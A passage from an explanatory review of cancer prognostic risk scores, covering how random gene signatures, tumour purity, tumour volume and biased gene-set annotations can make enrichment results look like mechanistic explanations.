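Tschodu, Lippoldt and colleagues (2023) made the largest recent comparison, in *Re-evaluation of publicly available gene-expression databases using machine-learning*. They used eight breast cancer datasets, limited to patients aged up to 70 who had tumours with oestrogen receptors and had not received chemotherapy. In each dataset, they fitted nine kinds of survival model to each of 100 random sets of 20 genes, 33 published signatures and five sets chosen by algorithms, giving 9,936 combinations. They trained the models on survival and measured the C-index in patients left out of the training, whereas Venet and colleagues used survival only to evaluate their splits.

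Published signatures tended to have a higher C-index than random ones, though the strength of the evidence varied between models and datasets. But on average, 44% of random signatures did better than one published 26-gene signature, and this figure was above 60% in four datasets and below 22% in three. The highest C-index, 0.84, came from a random signature, but there were three times as many random signatures as published ones, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

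Fewer than 1% of the combinations of any kind had a C-index above 0.775. Tschodu and colleagues take this as a sign that gene expression has a natural ceiling of about 0.8 for predicting breast cancer outcome. An established index based on tumour size, grade and lymph nodes reached a median C-index of 0.67 in their data, and age alone averaged 0.59.

Limiting the study to tumours with oestrogen receptors may have helped the random signatures track outcome, since proliferation is most informative in these breast cancers. Venet and colleagues cite earlier work showing that immune genes are associated with outcome independently of proliferation in tumours without the receptors and in those with extra copies of the growth gene HER2.

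### Prognostic genes, causal genes and drug targets

Smith and Sheltzer (2022), in *Genome-wide identification and analysis of prognostic features in human cancers*, tested whether a gene whose expression predicts death also drives the disease, and whether blocking it would help. They used data from 10,884 TCGA patients with 33 types of cancer and fitted a separate survival model for every gene in every cancer, using the gene's expression, its mutations and several other measurements.

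Genes whose high expression predicted a worse outcome were mostly involved in cell division. The most consistent was PLK1, which encodes an enzyme that cells need to divide and predicted a worse outcome in 18 of the 33 cancers. These genes were also more active in cancer cell lines that multiply faster and in tumours where pathologists saw more dividing cells.

Genes that drive cancer did not stand out in the same way. Smith and Sheltzer checked 31 oncogenes, which are genes that promote cancer when they mutate or become overactive, in all 33 cancers. Mutations predicted a worse outcome in fewer than 1% of the 1,023 gene-cancer combinations, about the same as for other genes. High expression of the oncogenes was no more likely to predict a worse outcome than high expression of random genes. In prostate cancer, expression of the oncogene MYC did not predict progression, but expression of CENPA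 did, although CENPA helps separate chromosomes and has no known cancer-causing activity. *Systematic identification of mutations and copy number alterations* found that in lung adenocarcinoma, none of the 3,996 genes mutated in at least 2% of patients was significantly associated with outcome at a false discovery rate of 5%.

A causal gene can easily fail to predict outcome, because a survival analysis compares tumours with other tumours. If every tumour in the cohort depends on a gene to a similar degree, the gene can't separate patients who live longer from those who die sooner. Different mutations can also have the same effect. In lung cancer, mutations in ALK, EGFR, MET and several other genes all activate the same growth pathway, so a tumour without one of these mutations may well have another.

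This comparison is limited because researchers identify oncogenes mainly by their role in starting and sustaining cancer, whereas a mechanism claim about a risk score concerns why some patients with cancer do worse than others. A gene could be essential to a cancer yet irrelevant to differences in outcome between patients. The results show that a gene's link with survival is a poor guide to whether the gene drives cancer, but they don't rule out that some prognostic genes affect survival directly.

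The results were similar for drug targets. Smith and Sheltzer matched approved cancer drugs with the genes they target, which gave 212 target-cancer pairs. High expression of the target predicted a worse outcome in 17% of the pairs and a better one in 12%, which is not a significant difference. Effective treatment could have hidden a link with poor survival, so they repeated the analysis with drugs approved from 2018 onwards, after TCGA had stopped following its patients. The result was much the same.

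Smith and Sheltzer also looked at the 50 genes whose expression most strongly predicted a worse outcome across cancers. Drugs or vaccines against 16 of them had been tested in patients, but only one, RRM2, is the target of an approved drug. Most experimental cancer drugs fail, so this record alone doesn't show that prognostic genes make worse targets than others. However, they found that half of the 50 genes are essential to all the cell types in a large screen of cancer cell lines, compared with 15% of the targets of approved drugs. Blocking a gene that all dividing cells need is likely to harm healthy tissue too, and drugs against PLK1 caused severe and sometimes fatal side effects.

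Even the direction of an association can mislead. Breast cancer patients whose tumours express more PD1 live longer, yet drugs that block PD1 help some of them. PD1 restrains immune cells, and a tumour with a lot of it contains many immune cells that can attack the cancer once PD1 is blocked. Someone who looked for drug targets among the genes that are more active in a model's high-risk group would have missed PD1.

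### Replies to the random-signature results

*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) defends the published signatures with a different test. It shuffles the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times and checks whether a signature predicts the real outcomes better than the shuffled ones. Forty of 48 published signatures passed. Passing shows that a signature is associated with survival, which Venet and colleagues had already confirmed for most of the signatures, but not that it is more strongly associated with survival than other gene sets are. The study also reports that most random signatures fail the shuffling test. This is surprising, because shuffling outcomes should give roughly the same p-value as an ordinary survival test, which most large random signatures pass.

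The same study argues that significant random signatures contain useful information, and it searches them for genes that appear unusually often. The top gene, TAT, was less active in the tumours of ten patients than in adjacent normal tissue. The study is right that these signatures contain information, since they could not predict survival without a real signal. But a difference between tumour and normal tissue does little to explain why some patients with tumours die sooner than others.

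Some published signatures do predict outcome better than random ones, including 18 of the 47 in the Dutch cohort, so the choice of genes can matter. But these signatures may do better because they track proliferation more closely. In the model with 100-gene sets, a random set correlates with proliferation at 0.84. A set of 100 genes that each correlate with proliferation at 0.6 would reach 0.99, so it would usually predict survival better than the random sets while measuring the same thing. To support a claim about a particular mechanism, a signature therefore needs at least to outperform random ones, and to do so after adjustment for proliferation too.

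Calling proliferation a confounder may undersell it, because fast-growing tumours are often dangerous and a signature that detects them reflects important biology. But that supports a claim about proliferation, not a claim about the importance of stem cells or wound healing. Venet and colleagues showed that an index of proliferation contains most of the information about survival in these breast cancer expression data. They stress that this does not show proliferation to be a core driving force of the disease's progression. Other processes may rise and fall with the index.

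Ng, Weigelt and colleagues (2012), in *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer*, agree with this criticism but note that a signature can be clinically useful without giving any insight into mechanism. For example, Oncotype DX, a test of 21 genes, predicts recurrence in breast cancers with oestrogen receptors. According to Smith and Sheltzer, giving chemotherapy to patients whom the test identifies as high-risk makes recurrence less frequent. That benefit doesn't depend on knowing whether any of the 21 genes causes recurrence.

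### What this means for a risk score

In the studies above, researchers start with a gene set and test whether it predicts survival. A researcher explaining a risk score instead starts with a score that predicts survival and looks for gene sets associated with it. The same problem arises here, because a signal that runs through thousands of genes can link almost any gene set to the score.

Consider three models that score slides of the same cancer. One counts dividing cells, and another measures the size of cell nuclei. The third recognises only the pinker slides from one hospital, which happens to treat more fast-growing tumours. Suppose each score correlates with proliferation at 0.4, and correlates with other genes only through proliferation. A random set of 100 genes whose activity correlates with proliferation at 0.84 would then correlate with each score at about 0.34. In a cohort of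 200 patients split at the median score, the set's activity would differ between the risk groups by about half a standard deviation, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The result would be the same for all three models, although only the first detects cell division.

A competitive test such as GSEA detects sets whose genes differ more than other genes do. It would therefore miss most of these random sets but detect the sets that follow proliferation most closely, such as those for the cell cycle and DNA replication, whichever model produced the score. This may be why such sets appear so often, including for the slide-based lung cancer score and the two liver cancer scores described earlier. In Shimoni's liver cancer data, a third of random gene sets predicted survival, and adjusting for proliferation removed the excess. A liver cancer score built from almost any set of prognostic genes would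 therefore probably show cell-cycle enrichment.

The high-risk group of an accurate score will usually differ in many gene sets, whatever the model has learned, because most features that predict a cancer's outcome, such as its grade, are related to gene expression in the tumour. An exception would be a model that predicted death only from signs of a patient's age, in a cohort where age had no relation to gene expression.

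The shared signal need not be proliferation. In the TCGA data for colon and rectal cancer, random gene sets did not predict survival more often than chance, so researchers can't assume that the breast cancer explanation applies to a colorectal score. Gene sets may still differ widely between the risk groups of such a score, because the score can follow some other broad difference between tumours. Researchers have to measure the candidate differences and adjust for them to find out which one the score follows.

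## Cell mixture, stage and tumour size as hidden explanations

Tumour samples differ in tumour purity, the share of their cells that are cancer cells. Tumours also differ in size and in how far they have spread. Any of these differences can produce a genuine enrichment result, which researchers may then attribute to processes inside the cancer cells.

### How the cell mixture changes bulk expression

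A tumour sample contains cancer cells, immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue. The supporting tissue around the cancer cells is called the stroma, and many of its cells are fibroblasts, which make the fibres of connective tissue. The bulk expression of gene j, averaged over all these cells, is

xⱼ = Σ πₖ μₖⱼ, summed over the cell types k,

where πₖ is the share of cell type k in the sample and μₖⱼ is the gene's expression in that type. Strictly, πₖ is the type's share of the RNA, so a cell with twice as much RNA counts double.

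Take a gene with an expression of 10 units in connective tissue and 1 unit in cancer cells. In a tumour with 20% connective tissue, its bulk expression is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. In a tumour with 40%, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Expression has risen by 64%, though no cell has changed. Two other events would give the same result:

| Tumour | Share of connective tissue | Expression in connective tissue | Expression in cancer cells | Bulk expression |
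|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| More connective tissue | 40% | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| More active connective tissue | 20% | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |
| More active cancer cells | 20% | 10 | 3.25 | 4.6 |

Comparing bulk expression between risk groups can't show which of these happened. The comparison also finds many genes, because all the genes that connective tissue expresses more strongly than cancer cells do rise together. If a gene set is made up of such genes, they move up the ranking together.

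*Systematic pan-cancer analysis of tumour purity* (Aran, Sirota and Butte, 2015) reports that expression of the genes CSF1R and JAK3 correlates at 0.67 across bladder tumours. The genes have no known interaction, and their expression probably correlates because both follow tumour purity. Holding purity constant reduced the number of strongly correlated gene pairs by 39.7% in bladder cancer and by 21.0% across 21 cancers.

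### Tracing mesenchymal genes to their cells

Several research groups had sorted colorectal tumours by gene expression, and one subtype had a poor prognosis and high expression of mesenchymal genes, which are typical of connective tissue. A common explanation was that its cancer cells had gone through EMT and become mobile. Isella and colleagues (2015) noticed that stromal cells also express these genes strongly, and tested whether the RNA came from them.

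They used human tumours that they and other researchers had grown in mice. In these grafts the human cancer cells survive, but mouse cells replace the human stroma. Human RNA therefore comes from the cancer cells and mouse RNA from the stroma, and the two species' genes differ enough in sequence to tell most of their RNA apart. Enzo Medico, a member of the team, reported in the *Conference report from the 2015 OECI Oncology Days, Portugal, 22–24 June* that mouse RNA was much more abundant than human RNA for the vast majority of the subtype's signature genes. The review *Teaming Up for Trouble* adds that tissue staining pointed to fibroblasts as the main source.

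This test assumes that cancer cells behave in a mouse much as they did in the patient. *Phenotypic and Transcriptional Fidelity of Patient-Derived Colon Cancer Xenografts in Immune-Deficient Mice* supports this. Expression changed considerably when a tumour first moved from patient to mouse, mostly because the human stroma and blood vessels were replaced. After that, the cancer cells' expression stayed stable for at least seven rounds of grafting. However, the mice lack a normal immune system, so the grafts can't show what human immune cells contribute. Knowing the source of the RNA also doesn't tell us whether poor-prognosis tumours contain more stroma or more active stroma.

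The result means the EMT enrichment in Shen and colleagues' high-risk group could come from mobile cancer cells or from a larger share of fibroblasts. Bulk expression alone can't distinguish the two.

Cancer cells do sometimes contribute. *Selective analysis of cancer-cell intrinsic transcriptional traits defines novel clinically relevant subtypes*, a later paper from the same group, measured only the human RNA in grafts and found five subtypes based on cancer cells alone, one of which showed signs of EMT and had a poor prognosis. *Stroma-Dominant Colorectal Cancer Harbors CAF-Rich Spatial Architecture and EMT-Associated Cancer Cell Plasticity* calls it unresolved whether stroma-rich tumours merely contain more stroma or also have cancer cells in a distinct state. It cites single-cell studies in which cancer cells, fibroblasts and immune cells changed together as tumours developed, so both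 may be true of the same tumour.

The part of the tumour sampled also matters. The review *Colorectal Cancer* describes work by Dunne and colleagues, who compared the centre of tumours with their invading edge. They concluded that differences in stroma within a single tumour can seriously confound its classification by gene expression.

### Estimating tumour purity

If cell mixture is a possible explanation, researchers need to measure it. Aran and colleagues compared four ways of estimating tumour purity in TCGA samples:

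| Method | What it uses | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ESTIMATE | Expression of 141 immune and 141 stromal genes | 81.1% |
| LUMP | Chemical marks at 44 DNA sites that are unmarked in immune cells | 76.1% |
| Slide analysis | Images of stained tissue | 75.7% |
| ABSOLUTE | Gains and losses of DNA in the cancer cells | 62.3% |

ABSOLUTE gives lower purity estimates partly because it measures cancer cells directly. ESTIMATE and LUMP measure non-cancer cells and subtract them, so they miss normal cells that are neither immune nor stromal, such as healthy lining cells next to the tumour. ABSOLUTE put 40.3% of samples below 60% purity and ESTIMATE only 8.9%, although ABSOLUTE estimates were available for just 11 of the 21 cancers.

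A difference in averages would matter little if the methods ranked samples in the same order. The three molecular methods mostly do, but they agree less well with the slide estimates. *Estimating and accounting for tumor purity in the analysis of DNA methylation* tested another method, based on DNA methylation, whose estimates correlated at 0.78 with ABSOLUTE's but at only 0.34 with those from slides. One possible reason is that the slide and the molecular sample come from different pieces of the tumour.

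An imprecise purity estimate removes only part of the confounding. Suppose true purity correlates at a with the risk score and at b with a gene, and that nothing else connects the score to the gene. Their correlation is then ab. If the estimate correlates with true purity at q and its errors are random, adjusting for the estimate leaves a correlation of

ab(1 − q²) / √((1 − a²q²)(1 − b²q²)).

With a and b both 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 before adjustment. Adjustment lowers it to 0.12 if q is 0.78, but only to 0.23 if q is 0.34. A gene set's correlation with the risk score may therefore persist after adjustment for purity simply because the purity estimate was poor.

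ESTIMATE has the opposite drawback because it computes purity from expression. Adjusting for it removes part of the signal of its own 282 genes and of any genes that correlate with them, whatever the reason for the correlation. The choice of method also affects which genes appear to correlate with purity. In *Systematic Assessment of Tumor Purity and Its Clinical Implications*, most of the genes that correlated with purity did so for only one of four kinds of estimate.

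Purity can also create a gene-set result in a study that isn't about cell mixture. *A linear mixed model approach to gene expression-tumor aneuploidy association studies* scored 7,802 TCGA tumours by how much DNA they had gained or lost. GSEA linked high scores to more activity in cell-cycle sets and less in immune sets. Normal cells dilute the DNA changes in a sample, so a purer sample gets a higher score and also contains less immune RNA. The immune result could therefore arise even if DNA changes had no effect on immunity, so the study re-examined it with purity estimates from Aran and colleagues.

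### Separating the cell types

Deconvolution tries to estimate the share of every cell type, not just tumour purity. It starts from typical expression profiles for each cell type and finds the shares that best reproduce the bulk expression. For the gene in the example, bulk expression is 1 + 9π, where π is the share of connective tissue, so a value of 4.6 gives an estimated share of 40%. But if the connective tissue in this tumour is unusually active and expresses the gene at 19 units instead of the typical 10, the true share is 20%, half the estimate. Using many genes averages out independent errors, but not this kind, because activated fibroblasts increase the expression of many of their typical genes at once.

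Other programs estimate what the cancer cells alone express. *Systematic Assessment of Tumor Purity and Its Clinical Implications* tested one of these and found that fewer genes correlated with purity afterwards. This shows that the program removed a signal related to purity, but it doesn't show that the remaining signal was accurate. Aran and colleagues warned in 2015 that estimating dozens of cell types is much harder than estimating purity, for which methods already give different results.

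Single-cell sequencing measures the RNA of separate cells, so it needs no such calculation. But laboratories have to break up the tumour, which destroys fragile cells and leaves others stuck in the tissue. The measured proportions of cell types can then be wrong even if the expression profiles are right. The method also captures only part of each cell's RNA, so a gene can read zero in a cell that expresses it.

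Spatial methods measure RNA in place on a slice of tissue. In some, each measuring spot covers several cells, so the mixture formula applies again within the spot. Others resolve single cells, but software must draw the cell boundaries, and a misplaced boundary can assign a fibroblast's RNA to the cancer cell beside it. Single-cell and spatial studies also tend to have few patients. The sample size for comparing risk groups is the number of patients, so 50,000 cells from ten patients give a sample size of ten.

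### A texture score that measured tumour size

Tumour size caused a similar confusion in lung cancer. Aerts and colleagues (2014) computed 440 features from CT scans, selected four, and combined them into a risk score using data from 422 Dutch patients. The score also predicted survival in three other cohorts, with a C-index between 0.65 and 0.69. One feature measured the total image intensity inside the tumour's outline, and another measured how compact the tumour was. The other two, grey-level nonuniformity and the same feature computed from a filtered image, were meant to measure how uneven the tumour's texture was.

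To find the biology behind these features, the researchers used expression data from 89 lung cancer patients. For each of the four features, they ranked the genes by correlation with that feature and ran GSEA on the ranking, accepting a false discovery rate of up to 20%. Both unevenness features correlated strongly with cell-cycle gene sets, which the researchers took as a sign that more heterogeneous tumours proliferate more. This finding concerns the individual features, not the combined risk score.

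The formula for grey-level nonuniformity shows a difficulty with this reading. Software divides the tumour into runs, which are lines of neighbouring points with the same shade of grey. If nᵢ is the number of runs with shade i, the feature is

Σ nᵢ² / Σ nᵢ.

A tumour with 1,000 runs spread evenly over ten shades gets 10 × 100² / 1,000 = 100. A tumour twice as large with the same texture has 200 runs of each shade and gets 10 × 200² / 2,000 = 200, so the feature doubles only because the tumour is bigger.

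Welch, McIntosh and colleagues tested how much this mattered in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019). They refitted a four-feature model of the same kind, then shuffled the points inside each tumour's outline, which destroys all texture but keeps the volume. In head and neck cancer, the C-index was 0.64 with the real scans, with the shuffled scans and with tumour volume alone. *Vulnerabilities of radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021), a commentary on this work, reports that grey-level nonuniformity had correlations with volume of 0.97 and 0.99 in the two cohorts, and that its filtered version had a correlation of 0.99 in both. Of the four features, only compactness was largely independent of volume, and it still added some information about survival.

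Welch and colleagues had no gene expression data, so they did not retest the cell-cycle result, but the correlations limit how it can be interpreted. If a feature correlates with volume at 0.99 and a gene correlates with the feature at 0.4, the gene's correlation with volume must lie between 0.27 and 0.53. Ranking genes by their correlation with grey-level nonuniformity is thus nearly the same as ranking them by their correlation with tumour size. Nobody reported these correlations for the 89 patients with expression data, but the feature's dependence on volume comes from its formula, so it probably holds there too. A simpler explanation for the enrichment than uneven texture revealing proliferation is that larger tumours express more cell-cycle genes.

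Putz and Fietkau also defend the original score on some points. Aerts and colleagues had compared it with volume, and adding it to volume raised the C-index in all three validation cohorts, though only from 0.63 to 0.65, 0.68 to 0.69 and 0.65 to 0.68. Welch and colleagues computed the features with different software and used a different head and neck cohort. Their test shows that volume accounts for most of the refitted model's accuracy, but it can't rule out that texture contributed slightly to the original score's accuracy.

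*Defining the biological basis of radiomic phenotypes in lung cancer*, a later study from an overlapping team (Grossmann, Stringfield and colleagues), used 636 features. Before publication, a reviewer raised the same doubt, asking whether oncologists would believe that a grey-scale texture measures cell cycling. When asked for tissue evidence, the team stained tumours for CD3, a marker of T cells. The p-value for agreement between the image feature and the stain was 0.13 in 15 tumours, and 0.008 after the team added more tumours and changed the statistical test. This supports a link between that feature and immune cells, but CD3 staining does not measure cell division, and tumour volume could still explain the link.

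### A neural network and the same question

Hosny, Parmar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, trained a neural network on CT scans from radiotherapy patients to predict two-year survival, then refitted its final layer for surgery patients. They correlated the surgery version's predictions with gene expression in 200 patients and ran GSEA on the genes ranked by correlation. Cell-cycle sets were again among the strongest results, with lower activity in patients predicted to survive.

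The team had refitted the final layer on those 200 patients, so their scores were not held out. The result recurred in another 90 patients, but the team had used them to choose the network's settings. The leakage is probably modest, since the final layer has only about 500 weights, and the recurrence in the second cohort makes memorisation unlikely to explain the whole result. Still, the team did not report the analysis for its untouched test cohort.

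Tumour volume is a less plausible alternative explanation here than for the 2014 signature. Among surgery patients in the test cohort, volume predicted survival no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51, while the network reached 0.71. Among radiotherapy patients the gap was smaller, with 0.64 for volume and 0.70 for the network. The surgery network's predictions therefore contained information about survival that volume doesn't. They could still correlate with volume, however, and the gene ranking used correlations that weren't adjusted for volume or stage. Part of the cell-cycle enrichment may therefore come from tumour size, even if the network's accuracy does not.

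Neural networks vary in how much they depend on tumour volume. In *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021), the predictions of two models built on predefined features correlated with tumour volume at 0.79 and 0.85. The correlation also exceeded 0.5 for two of three neural networks. The best model that used only images had a correlation of 0.22 and predicted survival better than volume did. We therefore can't tell whether a score follows tumour size just because it comes from a neural network, but we can compute the correlation in minutes.

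### What adjustment removes

The usual response is to add stage, grade, purity and volume to the regression that compares patients within hospitals. The score's coefficient then describes how expression differs between patients who match on all of these but have different scores. Adjustment can reveal differences as well as remove them. Aran and colleagues compared tumours with normal tissue in 12 cancers, and on average 13.7% of the differing genes dropped out after they adjusted for purity, while 11.0% were new. The immune gene CTLA4 looked strongly raised in clear cell kidney cancer until they adjusted, whereas in lung adenocarcinoma it looked raised only after adjustment.

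Whether adjusting for tumour volume gives the right answer depends on what causes what. Suppose a model scores tumours by volume. Large tumours outgrow their blood supply, so their cells run short of oxygen and express low-oxygen genes. Volume then causes both the gene expression and the score, so it is correct to remove the link between them by adjusting for volume. But rapid cell division in the same tumours increases their volume, which raises the score. Volume is then on the causal path from the expression of cell division genes to the score, so adjusting for it removes a real effect.

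The correlations can be the same whether tumour volume is a confounder or a step on the path from the gene set to the score. If volume correlates at 0.6 with both and is the only link between them, the set and the score correlate at 0.36 before adjustment for volume and at zero afterwards in either case. No regression on these data can therefore distinguish the two, which takes other evidence, such as repeated scans or an experiment that slows cell division. Even if cell division does drive tumour size, "the model detects proliferation" is too strong a claim, because a slow tumour that had ten years to grow would get the same score as a fast one of equal volume.

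Pathologists count dividing cells when they grade breast cancer, so adjusting for grade also removes some of the variation in proliferation. Adjusting for stage can create an association that wasn't there. Suppose a tumour reaches stage III either because it grows fast or because the patient saw a doctor late. Stage III patients who came early will mostly have fast-growing tumours, so within that stage delay is associated with slow growth, even if the two are unrelated overall. A score that picks up delay, for example through weight loss visible on a scan, would then seem to be linked to genes for slow growth.

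An adjusted analysis may also find nothing because too little of the score's variation remains. If a score correlates with tumour volume at 0.95, only about 10% of its variation is independent of volume, and the researcher needs roughly ten times as many patients for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% is independent, and the researcher needs roughly fifty times as many.

For these reasons, reporting the unadjusted and adjusted results side by side is better than picking one. *Transcriptome-Informed Digital Twins Reveal a Functional Response Landscape in Prostate Cancer* does this for purity, recalculating the correlations between expression and tumour grade with purity held constant as a check on the main analysis. Another option is to remove the score's dependence on the confounder. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* rebuilt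 a CT score for kidney cancer so that it no longer depended on tumour size, and the new score still separated patients into two groups with different survival. But the groups also differed in stage, so gene sets that distinguish them could still reflect how advanced the cancers were.

### When the cell mixture is the explanation

*Origin and interpretation of cancer transcriptome profiling* (Goossens, Hoshida and Aguirre-Ghiso, 2015) accepts that the mesenchymal signal in colorectal cancer probably comes from the stroma, but argues that the stroma itself makes tumours aggressive. It therefore rejects the assumption behind treating cell mixture as a nuisance, which is that only the cancer cells matter. Independent evidence that fibroblasts can remodel the tissue around a tumour and help cancer cells invade it supports this argument. If the argument is right, adjusting for purity removes the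 difference that researchers most need to explain.

More connective tissue in high-risk tumours can then fully explain an EMT enrichment result. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the cancer cells have become mobile. This matters for treatment because a drug against mobile cancer cells would have a different target from a drug against fibroblasts.

For scores from slides, cell mixture is also one of the easier explanations to test. Connective tissue takes up visible area on a slide, so a network can detect it directly, whereas a change in RNA inside a cancer cell may leave no visible trace. A researcher can measure that area on the scored slides and check whether the score rises or falls with it. They can also check whether expression of the EMT genes still varies with the score among patients with equal areas.

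The explanation fails if the cell mixture depends mainly on how the surgeon cut the sample. Aran and colleagues compared two portions of the same sample in each of 37 patients and found that the purity of the two portions correlated at 0.73, which suggests that purity is a stable property of the tumour. But purity was related to few of the patients' clinical features, and mostly to the tumour's appearance under the microscope, so they leaned towards sampling as the main source of variation. Samples from separate parts of each tumour would be a better test, because two portions of one sample share the surgeon's cut as well as the tumour.

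## How set names become a biological account

An enrichment program returns a list of gene set names with p-values. Curators and other researchers chose those names, mostly for purposes unrelated to the tumours being studied. Whoever writes up the result then picks a few and joins them into an explanation. Both the naming and the writing can add claims that the expression data don't support.

### Where the names and members come from

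A KEGG set includes every gene on the pathway's map, whether its product drives the process, blocks it or supplies a part. In GO, a gene that belongs to one term also belongs to the broader terms above it. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) uses a hierarchy in which "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process" lies below "lipid metabolic process". The set with the broader name therefore includes genes that slow the breakdown of fat as well as genes that speed it up.

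Many MSigDB sets come from a single experiment. Researchers treat cells with a drug or switch off a gene, then group the genes whose expression rises into one set and those whose expression falls into another. The name usually includes the first author, the treatment and the direction of change. The genes in a set may have little in common beyond their response to the treatment, because a drug also triggers stress responses and other side effects.

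Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, measured how much the genes in a set have in common. They had a language model describe each human gene from sentences in published research, turned each description into a long list of numbers, and compared the lists. With the four best models for this conversion, genes in the same set were clearly more alike than genes in different sets for 89% to 96% of GO process sets, but for only 25% to 38% of sets from drug treatments and genetic experiments. The comparison favours GO somewhat, since GO terms and the gene descriptions both summarise the literature, but results were similar for GO terms that curators added after the sentences were published.

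*Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models* describes a program that uses a language model instead of a curator to write a custom collection of gene sets for each gene list a researcher submits.

### One set with a misleading name

MSigDB's KEGG_ALZHEIMERS_DISEASE set has more than 160 genes and is based on an older version of KEGG's map of the disease. Some of the genes are expected, such as APP and MAPT, whose proteins build up in patients' brains. But roughly half belong to the machinery for oxidative phosphorylation, which cells use to release energy. The curators put this machinery on the map because Alzheimer's disease damages it.

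Suppose a researcher selects 800 of 16,000 genes, or 5%, as differing between two risk groups. By chance, an Alzheimer's disease set of 160 genes should contain about eight of them. If 80 of the set's members are energy genes and half of those differ, while the other 80 differ at the usual rate of 5%, the set contains 44. Its p-value is far below one in a billion, even though the genes specific to Alzheimer's disease differ only at the usual rate. Most of these energy genes are also in the sets for oxidative phosphorylation, Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. *Gene Set Overlap* found such sharing throughout MSigDB and two other collections.

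On the forum Biostars, a user called accibio reported a more extreme case in the question *DAVID returning invalid KEGG pathways in gene enrichment analysis*. The program DAVID listed one gene under oxidative phosphorylation, cardiac muscle contraction, Alzheimer disease and Parkinson disease, among others. KEGG's species code shows that the gene came from *Leishmania donovani*, a single-celled parasite with no heart or brain.

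The energy genes aren't specific to any organ either. Nearly every cell uses them, and muscle cells use them heavily, so a colorectal tumour sample that includes more of the bowel's muscle wall could show this enrichment. Calling the result "activation" of the Alzheimer's pathway would also get the direction wrong. The disease impairs oxidative phosphorylation, so more RNA from these genes would, if anything, suggest the opposite.

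*From SNPs to Pathways* tested 204 DNA variants associated with colorectal cancer and found enrichment for a pathway called "Alzheimer's disease–presenilin" under most settings. Under one combination of annotation program and gene catalogue, the pathway's false discovery rate was 0.19, so it no longer counted as enriched. A likely reason for the link to colorectal cancer is that presenilin is part of an enzyme that cuts many proteins, including some that control growth and cell contact in the gut.

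Plausible set names can mislead readers more than names like "Alzheimer's disease", which few would take literally for a bowel tumour. KEGG's set for apoptosis, a form of cell death, contains both CASP3, which carries it out, and BCL2, which prevents it, so higher average expression of the set doesn't show that more cells are dying. RNA can also be a poor guide to whether a signalling pathway is active, because cells often switch pathways on by attaching phosphate groups to existing proteins, which need not change the RNA of the pathway's members. "Activation" is a safer reading for the cell cycle, since dividing cells do make more RNA from these genes, but the difference in bulk expression could still come from a few more dividing cells or from a different mixture of cell types.

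### Well-studied genes

Gene set membership also depends on which genes researchers have chosen to study. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* counted over 1,000 GO terms for TGFB1, a gene for a widely studied growth signal, and two for C6orf62. A randomly chosen GO term is therefore over 500 times as likely to include TGFB1 as C6orf62. Another 611 protein-coding genes had no GO terms, so an analysis that uses GO sets leaves them out until someone annotates them.

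This imbalance can be mistaken for biological knowledge. Many programs predict what a gene does from its associates. If most of the proteins that a protein binds are involved in DNA repair, the program predicts that this protein is too. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, found that knowing only how many functions each gene had was enough for surprisingly good predictions, because a gene with many known functions is a good guess for almost any function.

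A few multifunctional genes can make many sets significant. Suppose 100 of 16,000 genes differ between risk groups, and a set of 20 genes contains three of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.00025. If 50 similarly small sets contain the same three genes, all 50 will have similar p-values. Leaving one of the three genes out of the analysis raises the 20-gene set's p-value to about 0.006, and leaving out a second raises it to about 0.10.

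*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Ballouz and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check of this kind, in which researchers repeat the analysis while removing the most multifunctional genes and see which pathways remain. The check can also discard real findings. For example, TGFB1 takes part in many processes, and if it does affect a tumour, removing it removes the evidence of that effect. A result that depends on a handful of such genes is better reported as a result about those genes than about the pathway.

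The opposite error is to overlook little-studied genes. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, used TCGA data to show that many genes implicated in cancer have received little research, so enrichment analysis will probably miss them. They found no sign that the number of publications on a gene is related to any objective measure of its importance. A gene could differ most clearly between high-risk and low-risk tumours and still be absent from the explanation because it belongs to no set.

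Enrichment results influence which genes researchers study next. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018) observed in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* that researchers concentrate on richly annotated genes instead of those with the strongest molecular data. Habit is only part of the reason. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, neglected genes tend to be expressed at lower levels and in fewer tissues, and to have evolved more recently, all of which make them harder to study in the usual laboratory animals.

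### Outdated annotations

Annotations also change while the patients' data stay the same. *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* added terms and annotations for kidney development to GO, then analysed the same lists of raised and lowered genes with the annotations from before and after the additions. Two programs each found significantly more enriched terms with the newer annotations, and most of the terms that were significant with these annotations had not been significant before. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) studied the same problem with gene signatures from 104 disease analyses.

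Many researchers have used annotations that were years out of date. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi et al., 2016) surveyed about 3,900 publications from 2015 and found that 67% cited outdated software that captured only 26% of the processes and pathways identified with current resources. A study from that time may therefore name one process as the explanation only because its software had no set for the others. Newer annotations help, but *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* found that the bias towards researchers' favourite genes has stayed consistently high over the years.

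### Picking sets and finding papers

A comparison of risk groups can produce dozens or hundreds of significant sets, but the discussion section of a paper has room for perhaps five. A researcher can choose five sets from 60 in about 5.5 million ways, and this choice adds to those made in the statistical analysis. Most researchers pick sets that make sense for the cancer in question, which usually means sets that other researchers have already connected with it.

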